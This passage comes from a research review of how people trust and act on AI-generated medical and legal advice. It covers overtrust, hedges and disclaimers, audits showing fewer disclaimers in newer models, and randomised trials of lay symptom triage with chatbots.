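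Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Newer models often answered most of the questions correctly when the researchers tried them, so people used to good assistants had some reason to trust this one. The experiments show how badly that trust can turn out when an assistant fails on an ordinary-looking question, but they don't show that access to a mostly accurate assistant leaves people too sure.

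These studies also can't separate the effect of fluency from the effect of having an answer at all, because people either had access to AI advice or had none. Nobody saw the same advice in a halting or hedged form. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once an answer was available, or responded to the answer's fluency.

### Surer of the AI and of oneself

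Advice can raise people's confidence in themselves as well as in the adviser. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day. In one of their two experiments, they randomly assigned some of the 300 participants to receive AI advice, and those people ended up more confident in both the AI and their own planning.

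The researchers had removed an important step from the AI's advice. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the step was missing, perhaps because an omission leaves no claim to check. An answer about headaches could be just as well organised but omit the question of whether the pain came on suddenly. The reader might then feel surer that they had considered everything, although this experiment tested only event planning.

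### Would people follow bad medical advice?

The most direct evidence about medical answers comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors judged the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 44% as low in accuracy. *NEJM AI* published a version of the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

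In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who wrote them and imagined that they were the patient. Their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Rating | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Less accurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
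| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers. They also found the accurate AI answers more trustworthy and complete. The last three rows cover what people would do next, and the differences there were small enough to be due to chance.

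Shekar and colleagues warn that people would follow potentially harmful advice and seek unnecessary medical attention. There is some support for the first claim, since people rated their willingness to follow the less accurate answers at 3.85 out of 5, about the same as for doctors' answers. But "less accurate" doesn't always mean harmful, because an answer fell into that group even if three doctors marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it "yes".

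The second half is weaker because the average willingness to seek medical attention combines people whose imagined problem needed a doctor with people whose problem didn't, so it can't show that the extra visits would be unnecessary. If anything, people were slightly more inclined to seek care after reading an AI answer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fluent answers kept them at home.

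The study is also a poor test of confident wording. In one published example, the AI's answer is less confident than the doctor's. Someone asks whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor's answer begins with "No", while the AI's answer is that surgery may help but isn't guaranteed to. Some of the doctors' answers also contain typing errors and clumsy sentences, so people may have preferred the AI's answers because they were tidier.

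Later accounts can overstate the result. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evidence that patients were more inclined to follow AI guidance. The participants were members of the public imagining they were patients, and their willingness to follow the two kinds of answer didn't differ reliably. The paper's own study separates attitude from behaviour better. It asked 385 UK adults to choose a level of care for a written case before and after seeing AI advice, and measured reliance only among people whose first choice differed from that advice.

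### Lawyers against a model

Legal questions can help test whether the same preference appears outside medicine. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected advice from lawyers and a version of ChatGPT on the same 18 UK cases about traffic, planning and property law. Members of the public rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

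| What people knew about the source | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When people didn't know the source, they were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice, by half a point or less on a nine-point scale. The result was the same in a repeat experiment. When the researchers named the source, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 110 people tried to tell which answers came from lawyers and did only slightly better than guessing. A label may therefore give people information they can't reliably get from the writing.

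Neither length nor readability scores explain the preference. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words against 170 on average) and scored as harder to read on a formula that counts long words and long sentences. Claude's messages in Liu and colleagues' quiz also scored as harder to read than the human partners' on such formulas. Perhaps difficult language makes an adviser seem expert, or perhaps a well-organised answer feels easy to follow despite its long words. The formulas don't measure organisation, and Schneiders and colleagues didn't ask people how easy the answers felt.

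The answers also differed in how they handled doubt. One person wrote that their father had received a ticket under a "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name as if it were correct and explained what the law prohibits. The lawyer presumed that the ticket came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and noted that it was unclear from the question whether the father was driving a car. The lawyer's reply was more careful, but a reader could easily find it less reassuring.

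Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether ChatGPT's or the lawyers' advice was correct, so their ratings can't show that people were too sure. In all three cases the paper prints in full, ChatGPT's answer recommends a solicitor or other legal help, while only one of the lawyers' answers does. People who were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice might therefore have been more likely to consult a lawyer.

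### Surer of what?

The experiments give good evidence that AI advice can make people surer without making them more accurate. None of them tested whether people then skip seeing a professional.

Whether a rise in confidence keeps someone from seeing a doctor depends on its size and on how much doubt they need before they go. Suppose someone's confidence that their headache is harmless rises from 67% to 79%, the difference in the quiz between people working alone and people chatting with Claude. They still think there is a 21% chance that it isn't harmless. If they took that to be their chance of needing care, they should see a doctor under the 2% threshold from the earlier example, just as they should have before asking. Real people may need much more doubt than that before they go. Someone who stays at home whenever they feel at least 70% sure would have gone before asking but not after.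 None of these experiments measured how sure people need to be to stay at home.

The effect of a confident answer also depends on what the person would have done without the assistant. Someone who says "I don't know" in a film quiz leaves the answer blank, but someone who doesn't know why their head hurts might call a GP, ask a relative or wait a week. If they would have waited anyway, a confident wrong answer hasn't kept them from seeing a GP.

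Flathers and colleagues' audit found that assistants often recommend seeing a doctor, so greater confidence in their answers can even lead people to go. The earlier headache answer, for example, combined a firm diagnosis with a referral for Friday. A reader who trusts the whole answer will worry less today and be more likely to go on Friday, while one who trusts only the diagnosis may not go at all.

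## Do hedges, disclaimers and warnings make people more willing to see a professional?

If an AI's answer can leave people surer than they should be, cautious wording might correct that and lead more of them to see a doctor. Researchers have tested hedges, disclaimers, warnings and AI labels on health advice, measuring how much people trusted the advice and what they said they, or someone in a story, should do. None of the studies below recorded whether anyone contacted a professional.

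### Fifteen chatbot replies

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) came closest to testing this question directly. In August 2025, its 115 participants, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges in which someone described a health problem and a chatbot replied. There were five problems (chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, recurring heartburn and a child with a high fever), with three replies for each.

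Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write the replies and told it to vary the accuracy of the advice, the tone (confident or tentative) and whether there was a disclaimer. After each reply, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the advice was accurate, that the chatbot sounded confident, that they would follow the advice, and that they would seek a second opinion.

People could often tell good advice from bad. For each of the ten accurate replies, between 62% and 87% of participants thought it was accurate, compared with 11% to 36% for each of the five inaccurate ones. In a statistical model that allowed for age, gender, health literacy and past chatbot use, inaccuracy lowered trust by about two points on the seven-point scale, and none of the other factors made a significant difference. None of the four statements mentions trust, but the trust score presumably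 comes from one of them. Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate themselves, and no clinician checked.

Participants rated the tentative replies as sounding about as confident as the confident ones, with averages of 4.98 and 4.87 respectively. The next table groups the 15 replies by accuracy and tone and averages the published scores.

| Type of reply | Number of replies | "Sounds confident" (1–7) | "I would follow the advice" (1–7) |
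|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate, tentative | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate, confident | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Inaccurate, tentative | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

Tone hardly affected how confident a reply sounded, but inaccurate replies were rated about 1.3 points less confident than accurate ones. Participants may have taken "sounds confident" to mean "believable". Their written comments suggest that words such as "probably" and "maybe" made them less confident in the advice, but two language models identified the themes in those comments and nobody checked the results.

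### Disclaimers and second opinions

Disclaimers were not consistently associated with wanting a second opinion. The share of people who wanted one ranged from 50.4% to 88.7% across the seven replies with a disclaimer, and from 40.9% to 88.7% across the eight without.

Both ends of the second range are uncertain. The paper gives the share for one of the rash replies (scenario 5) as 88.7% in one place and 87.8% in another, a difference of one person. The 40.9%, for an inaccurate reply about the feverish child, conflicts with other figures in the paper, so at least one figure is wrong. The paper reports that at most 20.9% of participants were neutral about any reply without a disclaimer and at most 15.7% disagreed, which means at least 63% must have agreed.

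The replies with a disclaimer were also more often accurate. Six of the seven were, compared with four of the eight without one. People are more likely to want a second opinion about bad advice, so this could hide a real effect of disclaimers. After the only inaccurate reply with a disclaimer, 88.7% of people wanted a second opinion, but about as many did after two inaccurate replies without one, so bad advice seems to have been enough to make people want a second opinion even without a disclaimer.

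"Disclaimer" covered several kinds of message. Some replies said that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion, while others told the person to consult a healthcare provider, which is a referral. Denecke and Gabarron classed one chest pain reply as confident even though it contained a hedge ("This could be a heart attack"), a referral to emergency services and a disclaimer that the advice didn't replace medical care.

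That reply also shows why wanting a second opinion is an imperfect measure of care-seeking. Following the reply means calling an ambulance, and people who look for a second opinion first may lose time, especially if they ask a relative or check another website. For this reply, willingness to follow the advice is the better measure of intended care-seeking, and it averaged 5.23 out of 7.

### Why the study can't show that tone has no effect

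Nobody checked whether the tentative replies sounded tentative to readers. One of them was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration. Try resting and drinking more water." "Probably" is a hedge, but "just" plays down the problem, and many people would find the reply reassuring. If the two groups of replies sounded much the same, we would expect similar ratings.

For each reply, Denecke and Gabarron's statistical tests compared how confident it sounded with how willing people were to follow it. People sometimes found a chatbot confident without wanting to follow its advice. The inaccurate heartburn reply, for example, scored 4.00 for confidence but 2.44 for willingness to follow it. The tests didn't compare the two tones either, so they can't show whether a tentative version of the same reply would have scored differently.

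The tentative and confident replies also differed in content. In the table, people were more willing to follow inaccurate advice when it was tentative (3.73) than when it was confident (2.62). This could mean that hedging makes bad advice more persuasive, but with only two tentative and three confident replies, their content could easily explain the difference. For example, most people would distrust the confident reply "That's nothing to worry about—just ignore it. Heartburn is never dangerous" in any tone.

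Everyone also read the replies in the same order, so practice or boredom could have affected the later ratings. Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge most of these problems and call their findings exploratory. Kim and colleagues changed only the hedges in their quiz, so it is better evidence about tone, but they didn't ask about seeing a professional.

### One sentence about a doctor

The best evidence that a disclaimer can make people more willing to see a professional predates today's assistants. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people use simulated voice assistants similar to Siri and Alexa. Each person read out four medication questions, and a research assistant behind the scenes played recorded answers.

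All the answers were harmful in the situation described. In one, a person with asthma who was taking a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant suggested aspirin and similar painkillers, which can cause bleeding. Half of the answers ended with a sentence saying the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor." The researchers then asked an open question about what the person would do.

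Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%). The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and kept the advice for each question the same in both, so the study is a much fairer test of disclaimers than Denecke and Gabarron's survey.

The experiment probably overstates what a disclaimer would achieve in practice, though. Each person heard answers with and without the disclaimer within an hour, so they could have noticed the difference and guessed what the researchers wanted. The disclaimer was also the last thing they heard before saying what they would do, and it contained the word "doctor". Even so, in 45 of the 64 cases with a disclaimer, people didn't plan to contact a professional. Since every answer was harmful, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would also send people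 to a doctor after safe advice.

The assistants also repeated each question before answering it, either correctly or in garbled form. People planned to follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases after a correct repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. A garbled repetition mostly made people want to look for more information, which they planned to do in 26 cases, compared with 17 after a correct repetition. People seem to have wanted to check the answer because they doubted that the assistant had understood the question, and to consult a doctor because the assistant mentioned one. Repeating a question correctly may make dangerous advice more convincing.

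In interviews afterwards, some participants found the disclaimer responsible and useful. One thought it showed that a "real company" had made the assistant, and another dismissed it as the company protecting itself. Several said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. Bickmore and colleagues measured only first impressions, so they couldn't test whether repetition had this effect.

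*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) shows why researchers shouldn't simply ask people whether a disclaimer influenced them. In this small exploratory study, 52 people read short paragraphs about medicine, finance and AI, and rated the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. People apparently gave middling scores even when there was no disclaimer to rate. Those paragraphs averaged 3.12, compared with 3.40 for paragraphs with a disclaimer in bold type at the end.

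### Longer warnings

A warning can also explain what might go wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026), Zhou and colleagues report an experiment with 500 US adults. They preregistered it by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

A comparison group of 116 people saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which named a risk, illustrated it with an example health conversation, and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. The cards covered either general risks of AI or risks specific to health, and some people also read about how language models work. Everyone then read the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on topics such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

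Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). If trust scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the comparison group trusted AI more than the average person who had read the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (d = −0.26). Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

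The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health information. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants wrote that people should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

The effects also depended on what people knew about AI, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two quiz questions. In the comparison group, people who knew least trusted AI most and were surest about when to use it. The cards reduced trust most among people who knew least. Only people who knew more became more confident about when to rely on AI, while people less inclined towards analytical thinking became less confident.

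Losing confidence may make people safer if they were wrongly sure that they knew when to trust an assistant, particularly if they then ask a professional. The experiment measured how confident people felt about their decisions but not whether those decisions were good, so it can't show whether this happened.

The study also did not measure care-seeking. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer AI to a web search for medical questions, but a web search was the only alternative they rated, and it could lead to a government health agency or to Reddit. One of the 11 trust questions mentions a situation that requires a professional, but the question is whether the person would use the hospital or clinic "backing these technologies", so a high score counts as trust in AI.

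The experiment also can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because even the comparison group saw a short disclaimer. The cards demanded much more of readers than anything a typical assistant displays. Each stayed on screen for at least five seconds, and readers were then asked how important the information was and whether they already knew it. A developer who put the same text behind a link shouldn't expect the same fall in trust.

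### Labelling advice as AI

Telling people that an AI wrote the advice is a simpler way to make them cautious. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) asked 1,502 US adults to read about fictional patients and judge whether each patient should follow the advice that patient had received. The researchers randomly told participants that the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice didn't depend on the label.

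| Source on the label | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Patient should follow it (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |

These scores average two cases, one about diet and one about chest discomfort. The AI labels lowered credibility by 0.3 to 0.4 points, but lowered agreement that the patient should follow the advice by only about 0.15. Describing the AI as a specialist nurse made no clear difference.

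In the chest discomfort case, some participants read advice to go to emergency care immediately, and others read that a heart attack was unlikely and the patient should manage acid reflux. Participants supported the emergency advice more strongly, by about 0.4 points on the four-point scale. But Landrum and colleagues found no sign that the AI label affected support for one kind of advice more than the other.

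Labels may not encourage people to seek care. Like a hedge that covers a whole answer, a label may make people doubt correct advice to go to hospital as well as false reassurance. It would help more on an assistant that often gives false reassurance than on one that usually sends people to a doctor.

Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who couldn't identify the source of the advice. Their results therefore apply to people who noticed the label, and the effect on all users would probably be smaller. Participants were also judging a stranger's decision, and people may be more sensible about a stranger's decision than about their own.

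An AI's recommendation to see a doctor might even persuade some people who avoid doctors. People who agreed with statements like "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to think the "AI nurse" was more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18) and there was none for ChatGPT. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), people who tended to put off medical care said they were more likely to act when an AI suggested a professional evaluation. They were describing their past decisions, so we can't tell what they would have done without the AI.

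### The decline of disclaimers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, many models stopped including them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said something like "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

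| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure of 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the fall from 2023 onwards is more reliable than the fall from 2022. Sharma and colleagues also report a drop for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't match their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. An equal-weighted average of the four models would be about 10%.

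Sharma and colleagues argue that every medical answer should include a disclaimer, adapted to how serious the problem is. The disclaimers that models used to include often did not match the seriousness of the problem. Across all the years studied, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer in a case and how often its answers were potentially harmful, so users could have learned very little about danger from those disclaimers.

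Image questions were an exception, because models included disclaimers more often for high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer. Models that interpreted images more accurately also included fewer disclaimers overall. Sharma and colleagues see this as a safety concern because accurate models still make mistakes. But more accurate models give fewer wrong answers, so the decline in disclaimers would be less worrying if the remaining ones appeared on doubtful answers.

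Later results are less uniform. In the November 2026 audit of mental health answers, Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or model generations. In answers to patients, the rate fell from 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 12% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Alibaba's models, it rose from 8% (Qwen3-8B) to 91% (Qwen 3.5 Plus), then fell to 4% (Qwen 3.8 Max). For Anthropic's models, it never exceeded 5%.

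How often studies find disclaimers also depends heavily on how they define them. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found health disclaimers in 83% of text answers about back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5. Flathers and colleagues looked for statements that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified, and found practically none in GPT-5's answers to patients. The back pain study found disclaimers in only 28% of answers to questions that included images, though one might hope for more caution when a model interprets a scan.

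Assistants still recommend doctors, even though disclaimers have declined. Sharma and colleagues excluded phrases such as "consult your physician" from their count of disclaimers. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* and found it in 97% of 908 answers from four models. None of these audits involved users, so it is unknown whether the missing disclaimers have affected anyone's decision to see a professional.

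### A hedge, a disclaimer or a referral?

Reis and colleagues sort answers on a single five-step scale of disclaimers and referrals: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, advice to see a professional if symptoms persist, advice to see one regardless, and advice to see one urgently. The scale treats a disclaimer as a weak referral and has no step for a hedge about the diagnosis.

| Message | What the reader learns | Closest evidence on seeing a professional |
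|---|---|---|
| Hedge: "This is probably a tension headache, but I'm not sure" | The diagnosis may be wrong | Kim and colleagues found less agreement with the AI, but didn't ask about professionals |
| General disclaimer: "AI can make mistakes" | Any answer may be wrong | Zhou and colleagues had no group without it |
| Disclaimer that mentions a doctor | A doctor's advice is better | Bickmore and colleagues found that stated intentions to contact a professional rose from 6% to 30% of cases |
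| Referral: "If you still have it on Friday, see your GP" | What to do, and when | Landrum and colleagues found more support for advice to get emergency care than for advice to stay at home, in a story about someone else |

The disclaimer in Bickmore and colleagues' experiment contained no information about the person's medication, but it did mention someone better to ask. It may have worked because this made it partly a referral. "AI can make mistakes" leaves readers to think of someone to ask themselves. Reis and colleagues also suspect that the type of disclaimer matters. They contrast Bickmore and colleagues' result with 2025 research by Henestrosa and Kimmerle, which they say suggests that disclaimers alone may have little effect on what people think or do.

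None of these experiments randomly gave people the same answer with a hedge, a disclaimer or a referral and then compared how many planned to see a professional. Several narrower comparisons are also missing:

- the same referral with and without a deadline
- a firm referral after a hedged diagnosis and after a confident one
- the same disclaimer on a correct reassurance and on a wrong one
- a disclaimer that people see once and one that they see under every answer for months.

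Comparing correct and wrong reassurances matters most for deciding where to put a disclaimer. Suppose again that 1,000 people ask about a symptom, 50 of them need care, and the assistant reassures everyone. Suppose too that, whether or not they need care, 6% of people see a doctor without a disclaimer and 30% do with one. These percentages come from what 32 people said they would do, so the result is only an illustration.

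Without any disclaimers, 60 people go, including 3 of the 50 who need care. With a disclaimer on every answer, 300 go, including 15 of the 50. If the assistant puts the disclaimer on only 200 doubtful cases, which include 45 of the 50, then 108 people go, including about 14 who need care. Limiting the disclaimer to doubtful cases would therefore send almost as many people who need care, with about a third of the visits. About 36 of the 50 would still stay at home, because most people who heard the disclaimer in Bickmore and colleagues' experiment didn't plan to contact a professional.

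## What do people decide when an assistant helps them judge symptoms?

Using an assistant is harder than rating someone else's chat, because a person with symptoms has to describe them, make sense of the reply, and then choose between staying at home, seeing a GP and calling an ambulance. Two randomised trials have tested parts of this process with written cases. Both measured which level of care people chose and whether it matched the doctors' choice, but neither recorded whether anyone sought care.

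### How well people judge without help

An assistant helps only if people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* is a systematic review of 19 studies, four of which tested laypeople. On average, laypeople chose the right level of care in 47.3% to 62.4% of cases, depending on the study. Language models did so in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and symptom checkers, which are apps built to ask about symptoms and recommend a level of care, in 11.5% to 90.0%.

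The averages hide large differences between kinds of case.

| What the case needed | Laypeople right | Language models right | Symptom checkers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 67.9% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| A doctor, but not an emergency | 70.8% | 94.1% | 69.7% |
| Self-care | 35.6% | 10.8% | 42.1% |

People were about as good as language models at spotting emergencies. They were poor at recognising when they could stay at home, and the models were much worse. A model that nearly always recommends an ordinary appointment will correctly judge most cases that need one without telling cases apart, so its overall score depends heavily on how many such cases the researchers include. Of the 19 studies, 17 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one area, often because they used invented, clear-cut cases.

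None of the 19 studies tested people and a tool together, and we can't predict from their separate scores how accurate people would be with a tool's help. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time, an assistant is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right in 38.5% of cases, both would be wrong in 13.5%, and only one would be right in the other 48%. The person could therefore end up right anywhere from 38.5% to 86.5% of the time, depending on which answer they choose when the two disagree.

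### The trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the largest test of people and assistants together in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten cases and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

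Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each imagined being the patient in up to two of the cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS one. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave each model the full case text and asked it the same questions.

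| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| People using it chose the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while chatting with people | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| People using it named one | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

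The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. People chose it 43.0% of the time across all four groups, compared with 20% for guessing. People with an assistant did no better than people using their usual sources, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. All four groups tended to choose care that was less urgent than the case needed.

Given the full case, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time. The drop in choosing the right level of care was much smaller, from 56.3% to less than 44.2%, but it matters more for a decision about care. Much of that error was already in the models' advice, since people who copied what the models recommended from the full case would still have been wrong about 44% of the time. Llama 3 is the clearest example. It named a relevant condition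 almost every time but chose the right level of care in less than half of its answers.

### Where the advice got lost

Part of the problem was that some people gave the model only some of the information it needed. Of the 30 chats that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began this way. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

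These participants had the whole case in writing and could have pasted it into the chat. Someone who is really ill has no such text and doesn't know which details a doctor would want. But they can feel their symptoms, and they have more reason to be thorough than participants who were paid £2.25 to take a survey.

The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. In the end, people listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions, so people could barely tell which ones to keep.

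Assistants suggested a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the chats, but fewer than 34.5% of people's answers included one. So around half of the people who saw a relevant condition didn't name one. The trial can't show whether they overlooked it, disbelieved it or thought something else was more likely.

The models also made some odder mistakes. In one chat, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and also the Australian emergency line. In two others, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the person gave more detail. But some people corrected a model that had misunderstood them. One person seems to have deliberately withheld information to check whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

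### Two messages about a brain bleed

In the trial's best-known example, a 20-year-old man has a sudden, severe headache caused by a bleed around the brain and needs emergency care. Two participants given this case asked GPT-4o for help and received opposite advice.

One participant wrote that they had a terrible headache, that their neck was too stiff to look down, and that light hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers, fluids and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other participant also mentioned the stiff neck and the light, but wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this person to get emergency care immediately.

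"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. The two messages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they differ in several ways (only the second describes the headache as the worst ever, and only the second asks what to do) and because a model can give different answers to the same message. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave each of 45 cases to 22 models ten times in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. One model, o4-mini-high, was right on some attempts and wrong on others for 20 of the cases. If the first participant had sent the same message again, GPT-4o might have told them to go to hospital.

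The two answers expressed about equal doubt about the diagnosis. The dangerous one said that the person "might be experiencing" a migraine or tension headache, and the safe one said that the symptoms "could indicate" meningitis or a bleed. The dangerous answer also advised consulting a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, but it gave no deadline and didn't say that a stiff neck was itself a reason for concern. The answers differed in what they told the person to do immediately, which a count of hedges and referrals would not show.

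### An app helped and ChatGPT didn't

In a German trial in March 2024, Kopka and colleagues avoided the problem of incomplete descriptions by entering the symptoms beforehand and showing participants only the resulting advice. They gave each of 600 people one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that had done well in earlier tests.

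| Right level of care | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| A doctor, but not an emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada improved people's decisions mainly by helping them recognise when they could stay at home. ChatGPT made its users worse at this. Both groups seem to have got better at spotting emergencies, but apparently only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case, and the improvements could be due to chance.

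The trial had no group that chose twice without seeing any advice, so some people may have changed their decisions just because they had a chance to reconsider. That can't easily explain the gap between Ada and ChatGPT, because the researchers assigned people to the two at random. ChatGPT received each patient's full account in this trial and still didn't improve people's decisions overall, which suggests that better descriptions of symptoms wouldn't have been enough to make the assistants in the UK trial helpful.

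Kopka and colleagues also report that people often ignored wrong advice. Among people who had first chosen correctly and then saw wrong advice, 21 of 29 using Ada and 22 of 36 using ChatGPT kept their choice. These counts may not be reliable, because the paper also reports that 170 people in the Ada group chose wrongly at first and then saw correct advice, but by its accuracy figures only about 141 in that group chose wrongly at first.

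The totals are more reliable. After seeing the advice, 73% of people in the Ada group and 83% in the ChatGPT group kept their first choice. Only 50 people changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT's advice, and the number who were right fell by about two. So at most 26 people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and at most 24 switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Keeping a first choice protects people from bad advice, but it also prevents them from benefiting when the advice would have corrected them.

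### When less urgent care is an improvement

Ada moved people towards less urgent care overall, with 48 choosing less urgent care than before and 32 choosing more urgent care. ChatGPT moved people towards more urgent care, with 39 choosing more urgent care than before and 11 choosing less urgent care.

A shift towards less urgent care is good if the people who now stay at home didn't need to go. That was plausible for Ada, because before seeing any advice, people wanted professional care for nearly 87% of the cases they could have managed themselves. But with the invented costs used earlier, two mistakes in 100 would cancel the benefit. If 100 people stay at home instead of seeing a doctor, the saving is 100 × 100 = 10,000. If two of them needed care, the harm is 2 × 5,000 = 10,000. A trial in which 48 people chose less urgent care is too small to distinguish one mistake in 100 from three.

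The two trials seem to disagree about whether people naturally seek too much care or too little. The German participants were too cautious about minor problems, while the British participants tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were. The choice of cases could explain much of this difference. Nobody can choose too little care for a common cold or too much for a case that needs an ambulance. The UK cases included a brain bleed, a blood clot in the lung and pneumonia, so participants had many chances to underestimate urgency. Few of the German cases were emergencies, and many didn't need a doctor.

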